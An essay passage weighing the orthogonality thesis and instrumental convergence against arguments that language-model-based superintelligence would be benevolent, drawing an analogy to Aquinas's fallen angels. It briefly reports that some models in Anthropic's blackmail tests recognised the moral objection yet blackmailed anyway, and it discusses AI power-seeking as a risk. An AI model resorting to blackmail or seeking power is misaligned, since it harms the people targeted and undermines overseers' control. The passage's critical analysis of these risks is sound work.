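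Several modern writers accept the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible but reject it as a prediction. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it "almost certainly wrong" as a prediction about superintelligence developed from language models, because such systems would carry human values. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) expresses doubt that a superintelligence would have a primitive understanding of morality. It describes an exchange in which a language model was asked what it would do if it were superintelligent and its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model gave moral reasons for not causing unnecessary harm.

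The model's answer to the question about cancer is evidence that it can recognise a moral objection, but only weak evidence of how it would act. Some models in Anthropic's blackmail tests also recognised the moral objection and went ahead anyway. Similarly, Aquinas's Lucifer sinned even though he would have answered the question about cancer very well.

The thesis doesn't justify a confident prediction of disaster either. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes from it only that if agents with most possible final goals would tend to seek power, we shouldn't be extremely confident, before releasing a capable agent, that it won't. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't establish how likely a hostile machine is, because developers don't pick goals at random. Aquinas could argue that most angels stayed loyal because God had given them an inclination to the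 good. If AI systems have a similar inclination, it must come from how people build and train them, so we can't infer it from their intelligence alone.
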